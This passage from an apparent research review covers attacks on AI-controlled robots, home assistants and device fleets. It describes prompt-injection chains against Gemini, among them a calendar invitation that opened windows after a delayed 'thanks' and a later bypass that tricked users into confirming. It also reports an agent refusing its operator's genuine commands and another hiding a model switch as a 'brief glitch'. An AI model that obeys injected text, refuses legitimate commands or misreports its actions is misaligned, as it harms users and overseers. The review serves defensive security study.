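Giving each robot a separate request reduced spread to the second robot from three runs in five to none. Five runs are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 52%, though there was also no spread in a test with three robots. The robots still shared a memory, through which the manipulation could spread. After 11 failed attempts, the researchers found a text that presented the harmful action as a way to protect the robots' own work. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's stated reasons in four. That robot acted on it in one run, after finishing its assigned task.

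Both groups found that an attack through one robot can make others misbehave, but in different ways. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attack spread by contagion, with robots passing a claim to each other. With LLaMAR's single request, one misled model sends bad commands to several robots, as the example hub does to the devices in a home. Sending a separate request for each robot prevents this, but a shared memory can still carry a claim from one robot's model to another's.

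### Claims that a robot can check

Robots have an advantage over software agents, because they can often go and look. The difficulty is that checking takes time.

Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated a warehouse where a central language model has accepted a false report of obstacles. The planning software sends robots around the reported obstacles, and their detours block other robots far from the reported locations, so the effects of the false claim also spread physically. They propose sending a few robots to check the report, rerouting only those that would soon reach a reported obstacle, and letting the rest continue.

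The study measured how much unnecessary travel this avoided:

containment = 1 − (extra travel with the response / extra travel if the team believes the claim)

If believing the claim adds 100 squares of travel and the response adds 20, containment is 0.8. With teams of 3 to 12 robots, containment ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 in all but one of the reported conditions. In the exception, three robots all had a false obstacle in their path, and containment was −0.65 because sending one of them to look added more travel than the detours. Simpler methods that checked everything first always caused more travel than believing the false claim. Every claim in these tests was false, so the results don't show what happens when a robot keeps to its old route and the obstacle is real.

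Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, studied an insider in a team of four simulated robots that measured 36 squares and pooled the results in a map. A robot could measure a teammate's square again, but each check used up one of its 14 measurements. If a robot chooses each check at random from E unconfirmed records, the chance that s checks include a particular one is

1 − (1 − 1/E)ˢ

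With ten records and ten checks, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When checks are that uncertain, the insider does best to lie rarely but make each lie as large as possible, because a small lie does less damage relative to the risk of an alarm. Many small errors, hidden in normal measurement noise, become the better choice only when teammates check about 89% of the records.

Without being told how much to check, robots run by the small language model Qwen3-8B checked 72% of one teammate's records, while robots that followed a fixed rule checked 35%. The extra checking limited the damage from an insider that followed a script. At the highest level of risk tested, the insider added a total error of 99 to the language-model team's map and 278 to the other team's, with each square of the map valued from 0 to 100. When Qwen3-8B played the insider, it put false information in nearly every record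 and caused 10 to 12 extra alarms per run, although its instructions allowed at most two. A more capable model might show more restraint.

These robots were much more sceptical than those in the patrols, but their job was also easier. They had information that a teammate might be lying, and a second measurement could show whether it was. The patrol robots couldn't take a measurement to check whether a supervisor had approved a handover.

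### Simulated teams and physical robots

All of these experiments took place in simulation. Huang and colleagues sent commands through the same messaging software that real robots use, so a physical robot could receive them. But they state in their first paper that every experiment was simulated, and in their second they leave validation on real robots to future work. Real robots have noisy sensors and delayed messages, and people nearby may step in. These conditions could break a chain of false claims, or make it harder for a robot to notice that a claim is wrong.

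The teams were also small, with at most 12 robots. In a team of six, a claim can spread from one robot to only five others, so the results provide little evidence about whether a larger fleet would be above the contagion threshold. Scores from different studies are not comparable because each study defines success by its own list of forbidden actions.

Researchers have used a different method to take over physical robots and spread an attack between them. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes a demonstration in which the security group DARKNAVY hijacked a commercial humanoid robot using only spoken commands. That robot then used short-range wireless to take over a second robot that had no network connection. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, a Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree models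 could let an infected robot find and infect others. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports a later attack of this kind on Unitree's G1 humanoid. A researcher named Laflamme tested the attack on two robots in one room.

These attacks spread through flaws in the robots' wireless software, not through the messages that planners use to coordinate. A manufacturer can fix such a flaw with an update. But Wang and Saxena point out that no patch will stop prompts that spread from agent to agent, because an update can't remove a language model's tendency to act on what it reads without also making the model less useful.

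## Tests on working home assistants and home automation

Some language models already control equipment in people's homes. Google's Gemini assistant, for example, can read a user's calendar and email and operate lights, heating and other appliances through Google Home. Text from a stranger could therefore cause the assistant to operate an appliance. One group of researchers tested this on Gemini itself, and another examined the messages that carry commands between agents and devices in a working home.

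### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used prompt injection to make Gemini switch on a boiler, control lights and open windows. Gemini's central language model, the *orchestrator*, responds to the user, selects what to do and passes jobs to agents for particular services, such as Google Calendar or Google Home. Each agent has *tools*, actions it can carry out, such as listing events or turning on a light.

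The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent fetched the titles and returned them to the orchestrator, so the attacker's text became part of the *context*, the text that the model takes into account during a conversation.
3. The victim replied "thanks" or something similar. The orchestrator followed the attacker's text and called a tool belonging to the Google Home agent.
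4. Google Home operated the device, just as it would have done for a resident.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to a basic limitation of language models, which can't reliably tell a trusted source's instructions from other text they read.

The attacker made the action wait for an ordinary reply because Google had blocked the direct route. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and a calendar entry couldn't make it start an unrelated one while it was still answering the question about events. But the attacker's text stayed in the context. When the user replied, the orchestrator chose its next action again, this time following the attacker's instruction to treat "thanks" as a request to open the windows. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), the independent researcher Johann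 Rehberger first demonstrated this kind of delay on Gemini in February 2024.

Wired reports that in a flat in Tel Aviv, the lights went out, the boiler came on, and the shutters on four windows rolled up at the same time. The paper describes raising the shutters as opening the windows, and bases part of its risk rating on burglars getting in. Raised shutters let people see into a flat, but a burglar would still have to get through the glass.

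The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices. They recorded the attacks on video but reported no success rate, so the study shows that the whole chain can work but not how often.

The attack also depends on the victim's calendar settings. Users can let invitations appear automatically from anyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that some of their attacks had arrived in an email subject or a document title instead. The paper includes email versions of two attacks, one that started a video call and one that stole email subjects. But all three attacks on home devices used calendar invitations, so the reply doesn't settle whether those would work under the default setting.

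### Fourteen scenarios and their risk scores

The three home-device attacks are part of a set of 14 scenarios. The table shows how Nassi and colleagues rated each one, first without defences and then with a set of defences that they assumed to be in place:

| Scenario | Risk without defences | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |
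| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler, controlling lights, locating the user, abusive messages | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The researchers didn't carry out the disinformation attack, which Rehberger had already demonstrated, or the worm, which they argue an attacker could build from the email theft.

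The scoring method comes from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario gets an impact rating, which is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. For the windows, this gives

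likelihood = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", which means that the attack is easy to carry out. The rating doesn't predict how many people will try it. The privacy impact was critical because somebody could photograph the residents, so the overall risk was critical too. The boiler had the same likelihood but only a moderate impact, so its risk was high.

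The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. The higher figure probably comes from the results table, which lists video streaming twice, once for each way of delivering the attack. That makes 11 out of 15, or 73%.

The lower ratings assume five defences, including user confirmation, limits on how many tools one request can start, and a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. Nassi and colleagues estimated that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The six scores become

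likelihood = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

This likelihood is just below 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would raise it to 1.33 and raise the risk for the windows from medium to high. The reduction is therefore sensitive to guesses about how hard the defences are to beat, and the researchers didn't test those guesses by attacking Gemini again.

### Google's fixes and the attacks that followed

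Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a statement printed in the paper, Google said it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions such as controlling devices, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out most of them on the real product.

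Wen told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare". Google can see far more of Gemini's traffic than outsiders can, but it also benefits if people believe such attacks are rare. An attack may be hard to find afterwards if the records show only a "thanks" and a normal command.

Google tested its fixes by rerunning the original prompts and many variations of them. This should catch a known attack in new wording, but it could miss one that works differently. One of the three researchers, Or Yair, soon found such an attack. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), published in June by Yair's employer, the security company SafeBreach, describes injections that arrived as message notifications on Android phones. Any app that could show a notification could deliver an injection, including WhatsApp and text-messaging apps.

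The old delayed instruction failed on every attempt, so Google's fix worked against the attack it was designed to stop. Yair then found by trial and error that Gemini would still open a window if it asked the user for permission and the user said yes. The new method got Gemini to ask for permission in a way that its security check recognised but the user didn't notice or understand. When the user said yes to a different, harmless question, the check treated the answer as consent. This restored the attacker's control of the windows, boiler and lights.

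A confirmation therefore protects a home only if the person knows what they are confirming. This is harder to ensure with a voice assistant, because people often use one while driving or cooking, without looking at the screen. If a manipulated model also writes the confirmation question, it can mislead the person who is supposed to check its actions.

Yair also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a task that would read out the user's recent messages every evening at eight. The calendar attacks had done neither. The memory is tied to the account, so a false entry made through a phone could affect what Gemini does on the same person's tablet or smart speaker.

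SafeBreach reported the new attacks on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement about the first set of fixes. That fits poorly with the estimate that beating such defences would take months and inside knowledge, though Google's defences weren't identical to the five in the estimate. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the attacks outside the research. It adds that Google made the fix on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything.

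Another attack through calendar invitations followed in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes an attack by the security company Miggo in which text in an invitation could make Gemini reveal private meeting details. Android Authority reports that, according to Miggo's head of research, the method worked despite the changes Google had made after the first study. Google has since blocked this attack too. The attack shows that injected text could still reach Gemini through the calendar, but it does not show that such text could still control a boiler, because it concerned only meeting data.

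### Stray speech and genuine commands

An assistant with a camera and a microphone also picks up speech and text that nobody meant as a command, such as a character on television saying "turn off the lights". *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell such input from genuine commands. The researchers acted out 17 video scenes in a room with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 scenes, the right decision was not to act. The other three were two genuine commands and a real fall that should have set off an alert.

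| Method | Acted wrongly (out of 14) | Acted when needed (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model, video only | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 |
| Third model judging between two others | 1 | 1 |
| Never acting at all | 0 | 0 |

The models rarely acted on stray speech, but only because they rarely acted at all. A program that always refused would have matched the best safety score. Every method that used these models missed the fall. Adding a transcript led to more wrong actions, which the researchers blame on errors in the transcripts.

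The sample is tiny, and the study tested openly available models rather than a product like Gemini. Still, it shows why counting blocked attacks is not enough to judge a fix. If Google's classifier also rejected genuine requests to turn on the heating, neither SafeBreach's tests nor the original study would have revealed it.

### How commands travel between agents and devices

After a model chooses an action, a message has to carry the command to the device. Many connected devices use a messaging system called MQTT, in which a central program, the *broker*, receives all messages. The sender labels each message with a *topic*, such as "hall/motion", and the broker forwards it to every device or program that has subscribed to that topic. A new light can therefore respond to a motion sensor by subscribing to its topic, without any change to the sensor.

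This arrangement suits sensor readings, which engineers designed MQTT to carry. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when language-model agents use MQTT to send commands. The testbed was a home-automation system in daily use, with five lights, three switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. Three agents ran it from a desktop computer, a phone and a small computer that passed commands to the devices. Each agent used a language model from a different company, but all three depended on one broker.

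Every message included the name of its sender, the time and an identification number. In normal operation, these records were complete for all 100 commands that the researchers checked. But the sender writes its own name in the message, and nothing in the system proves that it is true. The researchers sent four kinds of improper message to find out what the broker would do:

| Message | Broker's response | Possible consequence |
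|---|---|---|
| No sender named | Accepted | Nobody can trace the command |
| Another agent's name given as the sender | Accepted | The wrong agent gets the blame |
| Copy of an earlier genuine message | Accepted | The command runs a second time |
| Message sent directly to a safety-critical topic | Accepted | The command bypasses the agents' own checks |

The log would therefore look as complete after a forgery as before, and it could lead an investigator to an innocent agent. Signed messages would expose a false name, but Zhan and colleagues found no signing in the agent software they used and did not test signing as a remedy.

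The broker's acceptance means only that it would forward the message, and the study doesn't report how many lights or switches then changed state. An attacker would also have to reach the broker, which was on a private network closed to the internet. They could do that with stolen credentials, a stolen phone that was already connected, or a malicious add-on that they got one of the agents to install. One message could then reach many machines, because a message on a shared topic goes to every subscriber. On a larger, five-computer version of the testbed, sending such a message took about 35 ms regardless of how many agents received it.

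### From command to device in 117 milliseconds

Zhan and colleagues timed 150 commands from the moment an agent sent one until the system confirmed that a light had switched. The average was about 117 ms:

36.4 (message to broker) + 28.6 (check of the light's state) + 27.6 (switching) + 24.1 (confirmation) = 116.7 ms

The language model takes additional time to choose an action. A forged command avoids this delay because no model has to choose.

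No person could react in 117 ms, but a monitoring program might. The researchers estimated that a door lock takes about 500 ms to move, so a monitor that received the record after 117 ms would have almost 400 ms left to stop the bolt. A motorised valve takes one to two seconds. An electronic switch with no moving parts takes less than 5 ms, so the monitor would be too late. These times are for typical devices, as the testbed had no lock or valve. The monitor would also need a way to detect that the command was wrong, which it wouldn't have if the forgery were correctly labelled.

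### An agent out of contact

A monitor is useless while an agent is disconnected. When the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, its agent had to switch to USB and took 35.7 seconds to regain contact. Reconnecting to the broker took only about 9 ms in a separate test, so nearly all of the delay came from the phone's network software.

During those 36 seconds, the agent could neither receive an order to stop nor report what it had just done. In this testbed it couldn't switch the lights either, because those commands also went through the broker. Losing contact would be more dangerous with an agent that controls a motor or a lock directly. The gap would probably be shorter in an ordinary home, where a phone would switch to the mobile network. The USB route is mainly a tool for software developers, and Zhan and colleagues treat their figure as an upper limit.

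The agents could also lose track of each other without any attack or disconnection. They had no shared record of their work at first, so they copied task descriptions into their messages. Within minutes the copies differed, and no agent detected the differences. The researchers solved this by adding a shared record that listed which agent made each change.

### An agent that stopped trusting its operator

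A series of obviously forged messages had the unplanned effect of making the agent that coordinated the others treat everything on MQTT as a possible attack. It then refused genuine commands that its operator sent over MQTT until a person confirmed them through Telegram, a separate messaging service.

An attacker could use this to lock owners out of their own system without hijacking any agent. The forgeries wouldn't have to be convincing, since clumsy ones caused the problem. The simulated patrol robots had the opposite weakness of acting too readily on false claims from teammates. Telling agents to be more suspicious would only replace one kind of failure with the other.

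The researchers saw this happen in one agent on one testbed. They don't report how many forgeries it took or whether the other two models would have reacted the same way. A conventional program that ignored badly formed messages would have kept obeying the operator.

### Different links in the same chain

Nassi and colleagues used prompt injection in their Gemini study, which shows that outside text can make a model choose the wrong action and that several kinds of device will then carry it out. Zhan and colleagues deliberately left prompt injection out of their MQTT study, which covers what happens after the model chooses an action and shows that the system does little to check who sent a command.

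A defence for one link may not protect the other. When Gemini raised the shutters, the command came from the genuine assistant on the genuine account, so a signature on it would have been valid. The confirmations Google added to Gemini couldn't stop a forger who sent commands straight to a broker. A home with both weaknesses would need both defences, or a device that applies its own limits whatever command it receives, such as a boiler with a thermostat.

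Zhan and colleagues conclude that a system's architecture determines its security more than any protection in the model or its prompts. They never attacked a model, so their measurements can't support that comparison. The Gemini results are evidence against their conclusion, because an attacker in those tests controlled devices without forging any device commands.

Each study took place in a single home with a handful of devices. Neither involved operating a door lock, although both papers mention unlocking a door as a danger. The weakness in Gemini also affected users outside the flat in Tel Aviv, and an attacker could send the invitation to thousands of them with hardly any extra work. That would be a common-cause failure, but the victims would ask about their calendars and reply at different times, so their boilers wouldn't all come on at once and strain the power grid. A scheduled task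 could remove that protection by acting in every home at the same minute, but SafeBreach demonstrated scheduling only with a task that read messages.

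## Incidents in deployed fleets

The tests on home assistants affected one home at a time, but faults in deployed fleets have exposed or stopped thousands of machines at once, and in one case millions. The table covers the same four questions for each incident.

| Incident | Was a model manipulated? | Was there an attacker? | Route to many machines | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike security update, July 2024 | No | No | Common cause: one faulty file | Computers crashed, disrupting hospitals and airlines |
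| Ecovacs robot vacuums, 2024 | None reported | Yes | Not reported | Hackers misused the speakers |
| Unitree robots, flaw disclosed September 2025 | None reported | Only researchers | Common cause, with contagion possible | None reported outside tests |
| Waymo cars in San Francisco, December 2025 | None reported | None reported | Common cause and physical coupling | Stalled cars blocked streets and an ambulance |
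| DJI Romo robot vacuums, February 2026 | None reported | No, a customer found the flaw by accident | Common cause: one server fault | None reported |
| Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, March 2026 | None reported | None reported | Probably common cause | Over 100 cars stopped, some in fast traffic |
| Waymo cars in San Francisco, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | Physical coupling: a traffic jam | Dozens of cars stuck, some towed |
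| US technology outages, November 2026 | None reported | Officials found none | Separate causes | Flights grounded for over four hours |

The lack of reported incidents doesn't mean that investigators checked the models and ruled out manipulation. The closest thing to a field case is the Gemini demonstration, in which researchers operated real appliances but attacked only their own accounts.

### A fault on a server and a fault in an update

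The DJI case began when a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, tried to steer his new robot vacuum with a game controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the login details for his own vacuum also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and seen maps of their owners' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

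The vacuums exchanged messages with DJI's servers through MQTT, the messaging system also used in the home that Zhan and colleagues studied. Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that the server checked whether a user had logged in but not which vacuums that user owned. DJI said the connection had been encrypted throughout, which DroneXL (2026) called true but irrelevant, since encryption doesn't keep out someone who has already logged in. Zhan and colleagues cite the case as an example of compromised credentials, but Azdoufal used his own credentials.

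No vacuum passed anything to another, so this was a common-cause failure. Because the fault was on the server, DJI could fix it without any action from owners. It released fixes on 8 and 10 February. But DroneXL reports that a DJI spokesperson had said the flaw was fixed shortly before Azdoufal showed a journalist that thousands of vacuums were still reachable. A maker's statement that it has fixed a fleet is therefore weaker evidence than an outside test.

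The CrowdStrike failure affected far more machines. The company's security program compares activity on a Windows computer with patterns in files that CrowdStrike sends out. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a version of the program released in February 2024 allowed these patterns to refer to 21 values but supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the last place, which accepts anything, so the program never read the missing value. On 19 July, a new file required the program to check that value. The program tried to read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

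The program also contains trained models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from them. Nobody planted the fault, but it resembled a backdoor in that it passed the tests, did harm only with a particular input, and was already on customers' computers when that input arrived.

Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file that caused the outage was available for 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected computers, or roughly 109,000 for every minute the file was live. The share of machines that fail is a poor guide to the harm, because these were less than 1% of all Windows devices but included computers that hospitals and airlines depended on.

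Recovery took much longer than the failure. Many computers kept crashing and restarting, so withdrawing the file didn't repair them. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running the program were back online. CrowdStrike says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

CrowdStrike distributes models in full releases of its program, not in the files it sends out rapidly, so a manipulated model might not reach millions of devices as quickly as this file did. It could stay on them longer, though. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes, but it would probably take longer to notice a model that kept running and occasionally gave a wrong answer.

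### Robots that could infect each other

Among these incidents, only the Unitree flaw could plausibly have spread by contagion. It affected two kinds of four-legged robot and two humanoids. According to the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), all of them ran software from a common codebase, so they shared the flaw that made contagion possible. A robot with different software might have received the same wireless message without harm.

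The record lists the flaw's exploitation status as proof of concept, meaning researchers had shown an attack could work. Their published example only restarted a robot, according to IEEE RAS. The "army of robots" that Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, described was a prediction.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They went public on 20 September, after the company stopped replying. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris warned that an attacker could stop an infected robot from installing new software, in which case an update would protect healthy robots but not repair infected ones.

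Unitree responded better to the flaws that Olivier Laflamme found in its G1 humanoid in 2026. Security Affairs reports that the company fixed the flaws on its own servers within about two months, but that those in the robot's Bluetooth software were harder to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists software versions up to 1.5.2 on one G1 model as vulnerable.

Laflamme also said that an attacker with full control of a G1 could replace its image-recognition models, plant a backdoor in them or disable its collision detection. But an attacker who already controls the motors has less reason to tamper with the models, unless the aim is to make later accidents look like malfunctions.

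Galaxus' *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots* mentions that hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 and misused their speakers. This is the only case in the table with a malicious attacker, and nobody has reported that it involved changing a model.

### Driverless cars that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). The traffic lights went out too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But some cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing, and others in the middle of junctions.

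Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a precaution: the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

A small overload is enough to cause long delays. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute from cars but 12 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 12 minutes to reach the front.

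Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have prevented some cars from contacting the staff. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have had to move one car before another could leave, which is difficult if the support system treats each car separately.

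GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation based on public records, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

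Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals. The 1,600 stops are consistent with this, since some of those cars may have been stuck behind other traffic, as human drivers were. The blocked ambulance is clearer evidence that the cars made the emergency worse.

Waymo paused the service and has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for confirmation. It also gives the whole fleet a new shared input, so Waymo will have to make sure nobody can send the cars a false report.

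The stoppage in Wuhan had no such obvious trigger. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it began at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One saw a message on the car's screen saying staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

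Police reported no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggest that a fault in cloud communication or in the software triggered a "safe stop" in every affected car. Stopping may be sensible for one malfunctioning car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous when 100 cars stop at once, some of them on a fast road.

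If the analysts are right, the cars failed through a common cause, since over 100 cars on different roads are unlikely to have stopped within minutes by blocking each other. If they are right, an attacker could also cause a similar stoppage by triggering the safe stop, without fooling any driving model. But a Reuters report from 1 April, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), said the cause was still under investigation, so it is uncertain how the cars came to stop and whether an attacker was involved.

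On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of battery power and had to be towed. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) adds that the cars blocked traffic. The jam drained some cars' batteries, and those cars then made the jam worse. This could happen without any fault in the cars' models or messages. Separately, one car caught fire because it had driven over a lit firework.

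### Failures that happen at the same time

In November 2026, a series of technology outages in the United States led many people to suspect a single cause. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* and CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) report these explanations:

| System | Date | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | About 12 November | Hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
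| Federal Aviation Administration network | 13 November | Overload after a routine router replacement |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug affecting its hardware |
| Apple services | 17 November | Internal update |
| National Security Agency network | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance |

Officials said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). KSL also reports a confirmed cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system in the same month, but this doesn't show that attackers caused outages elsewhere.

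The outages form a cascade only if at least one of them caused another. If the reported causes are correct, the router replacement would have overloaded the aviation network even if Microsoft's email had been working. CityNews describes a clearer case from the previous month, when a power problem at a London data centre on 20 October interrupted 38 Google Cloud services and banking apps that relied on Google. Those apps would presumably have kept working if the data centre had.

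In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the technology executive T.J. Marlin calls it "statistically improbable" that the November outages were pure coincidence and suggests a shared supplier, update or dependency. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin considers a common agent very unlikely but says nobody can rule it out.

Marlin's argument depends on how often large outages normally happen and how many weeks people have had to notice a cluster. Suppose they occur independently, at an average of one a week. The chance of six or more in a particular week is then

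1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120) ≈ 0.06%

The cluster of outages may be less improbable than it looks, but nobody can judge that without knowing the normal outage rate. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* cites an analysis that found no worse sequence since 2013, a span of about 676 weeks. The chance of at least one such week in that time is about 33%, but it falls to about 1% if the normal rate is only one outage every two weeks.

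The rate of outages may also have risen. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner said that AI is finding so many security flaws that companies and agencies have to install fixes quickly, often all at once. In the same calculation, doubling the rate from one outage every two weeks to one a week makes a week with six outages about 42 times as likely. Pressure to patch can therefore produce clusters of outages even if no outage causes another and no two organisations install the same faulty update.

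### Why a manipulated model could go unnoticed

A manipulated model is harder to identify than a failed router because an attack and an innocent error can leave the same log entry. Suppose the example hub's log records that the model output "Home" at 14:03 and the door unlocked. A cat could have caused this, and so could an attack on the hub's inputs, weights or training.

To tell the possible causes of a malfunction apart, an investigator would need the model's inputs, its version and a fingerprint of its weights at the time of the malfunction. Few household devices keep such records. Restarting the hub would also erase a flipped bit, which would destroy the evidence.

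A log may not show which model made a decision. Zhan and colleagues overloaded the local model of an agent on their phone with sensor data, and the software switched to a cloud model without telling the user. The messages to other devices looked the same as before, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers discovered the switch by recording the phone's network traffic, which an ordinary household wouldn't do.

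Comparing many devices doesn't always reveal an attack. If 10,000 hubs each give one false "Home" a month by accident, the fleet averages about 333 errors a day. Random variation would typically change that by about 18, so ten more caused by an attacker would be hard to detect from the total. If all ten were on one street, the pattern would be obvious only to someone who sorted the errors by location.

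Even if the maker finds that someone altered a model, it may not be able to tell who did it. Messages can carry a false sender name, and a poisoned model may have come from a supplier months earlier. The maker usually has most of the evidence and may have commercial reasons not to publish it. When the cars stopped in Wuhan, only Baidu had the records that might explain why.

Incident databases may not fill the gap, because they use different categories. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the DJI case (*Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, 2026) because the vacuums use AI to navigate, although the fault was in the server's access checks. Counting such entries would overstate the number of attacks on models. If a maker reported a poisoned model as a software fault, the count would miss that attack.

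### From accidents to the chance of an attack

The known incidents provide real figures for how far and how fast a shared fault can spread and how long repairs take, but not for how often models are deliberately attacked. Even if a search of every published incident report found no manipulated model, the expected number of such reports could still be up to about three under standard statistical assumptions. If investigators recognised only one in 20 manipulated models, three reports would correspond to about 60 real cases. Nobody knows the actual recognition rate, so a lack of reports can't show that such attacks are rare.

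The taxis in Wuhan stopped at about nine in the evening, whereas an attacker could choose a worse time, such as the morning rush hour or an evacuation. But an attacker would first have to find a flaw and gain access to the fleet, while the CrowdStrike file went out through the company's own update system. An attack could therefore do more harm than an accident that causes the same fault, and still be much less likely.

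## Tests of safeguards and the rules that require them

Manufacturers don't know how often attackers manipulate models, but they can make an attack harder and limit the damage if one succeeds. In the example home, some safeguards prevent anyone from altering the hub's model, and others stop a false message before it reaches the lock. The rest limit what the lock will do or how many homes receive a bad update.

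The evidence for such safeguards is uneven. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (Alotaibi, 2025) compared more than forty studies of defences for connected devices. Methods such as training a model on attacked data made it more robust, but researchers had often tested them only on particular datasets or attacks, and not extensively in large deployments. Signatures and access controls have long been used in ordinary software, but few experiments have measured how well they contain a manipulated model.

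### Signed models, secure start-up and attestation

A manufacturer can sign a model file so that a device can detect any later change. The manufacturer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight in the hub's model from −2 to −1 would give a completely different fingerprint. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the fingerprint. Each hub holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, and doesn't load a file whose signature fails this check.

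An attacker who can edit the model file may also be able to edit the program that checks it. *Secure start-up* deals with this by starting from code that the factory has permanently stored in the chip. That code checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the model.

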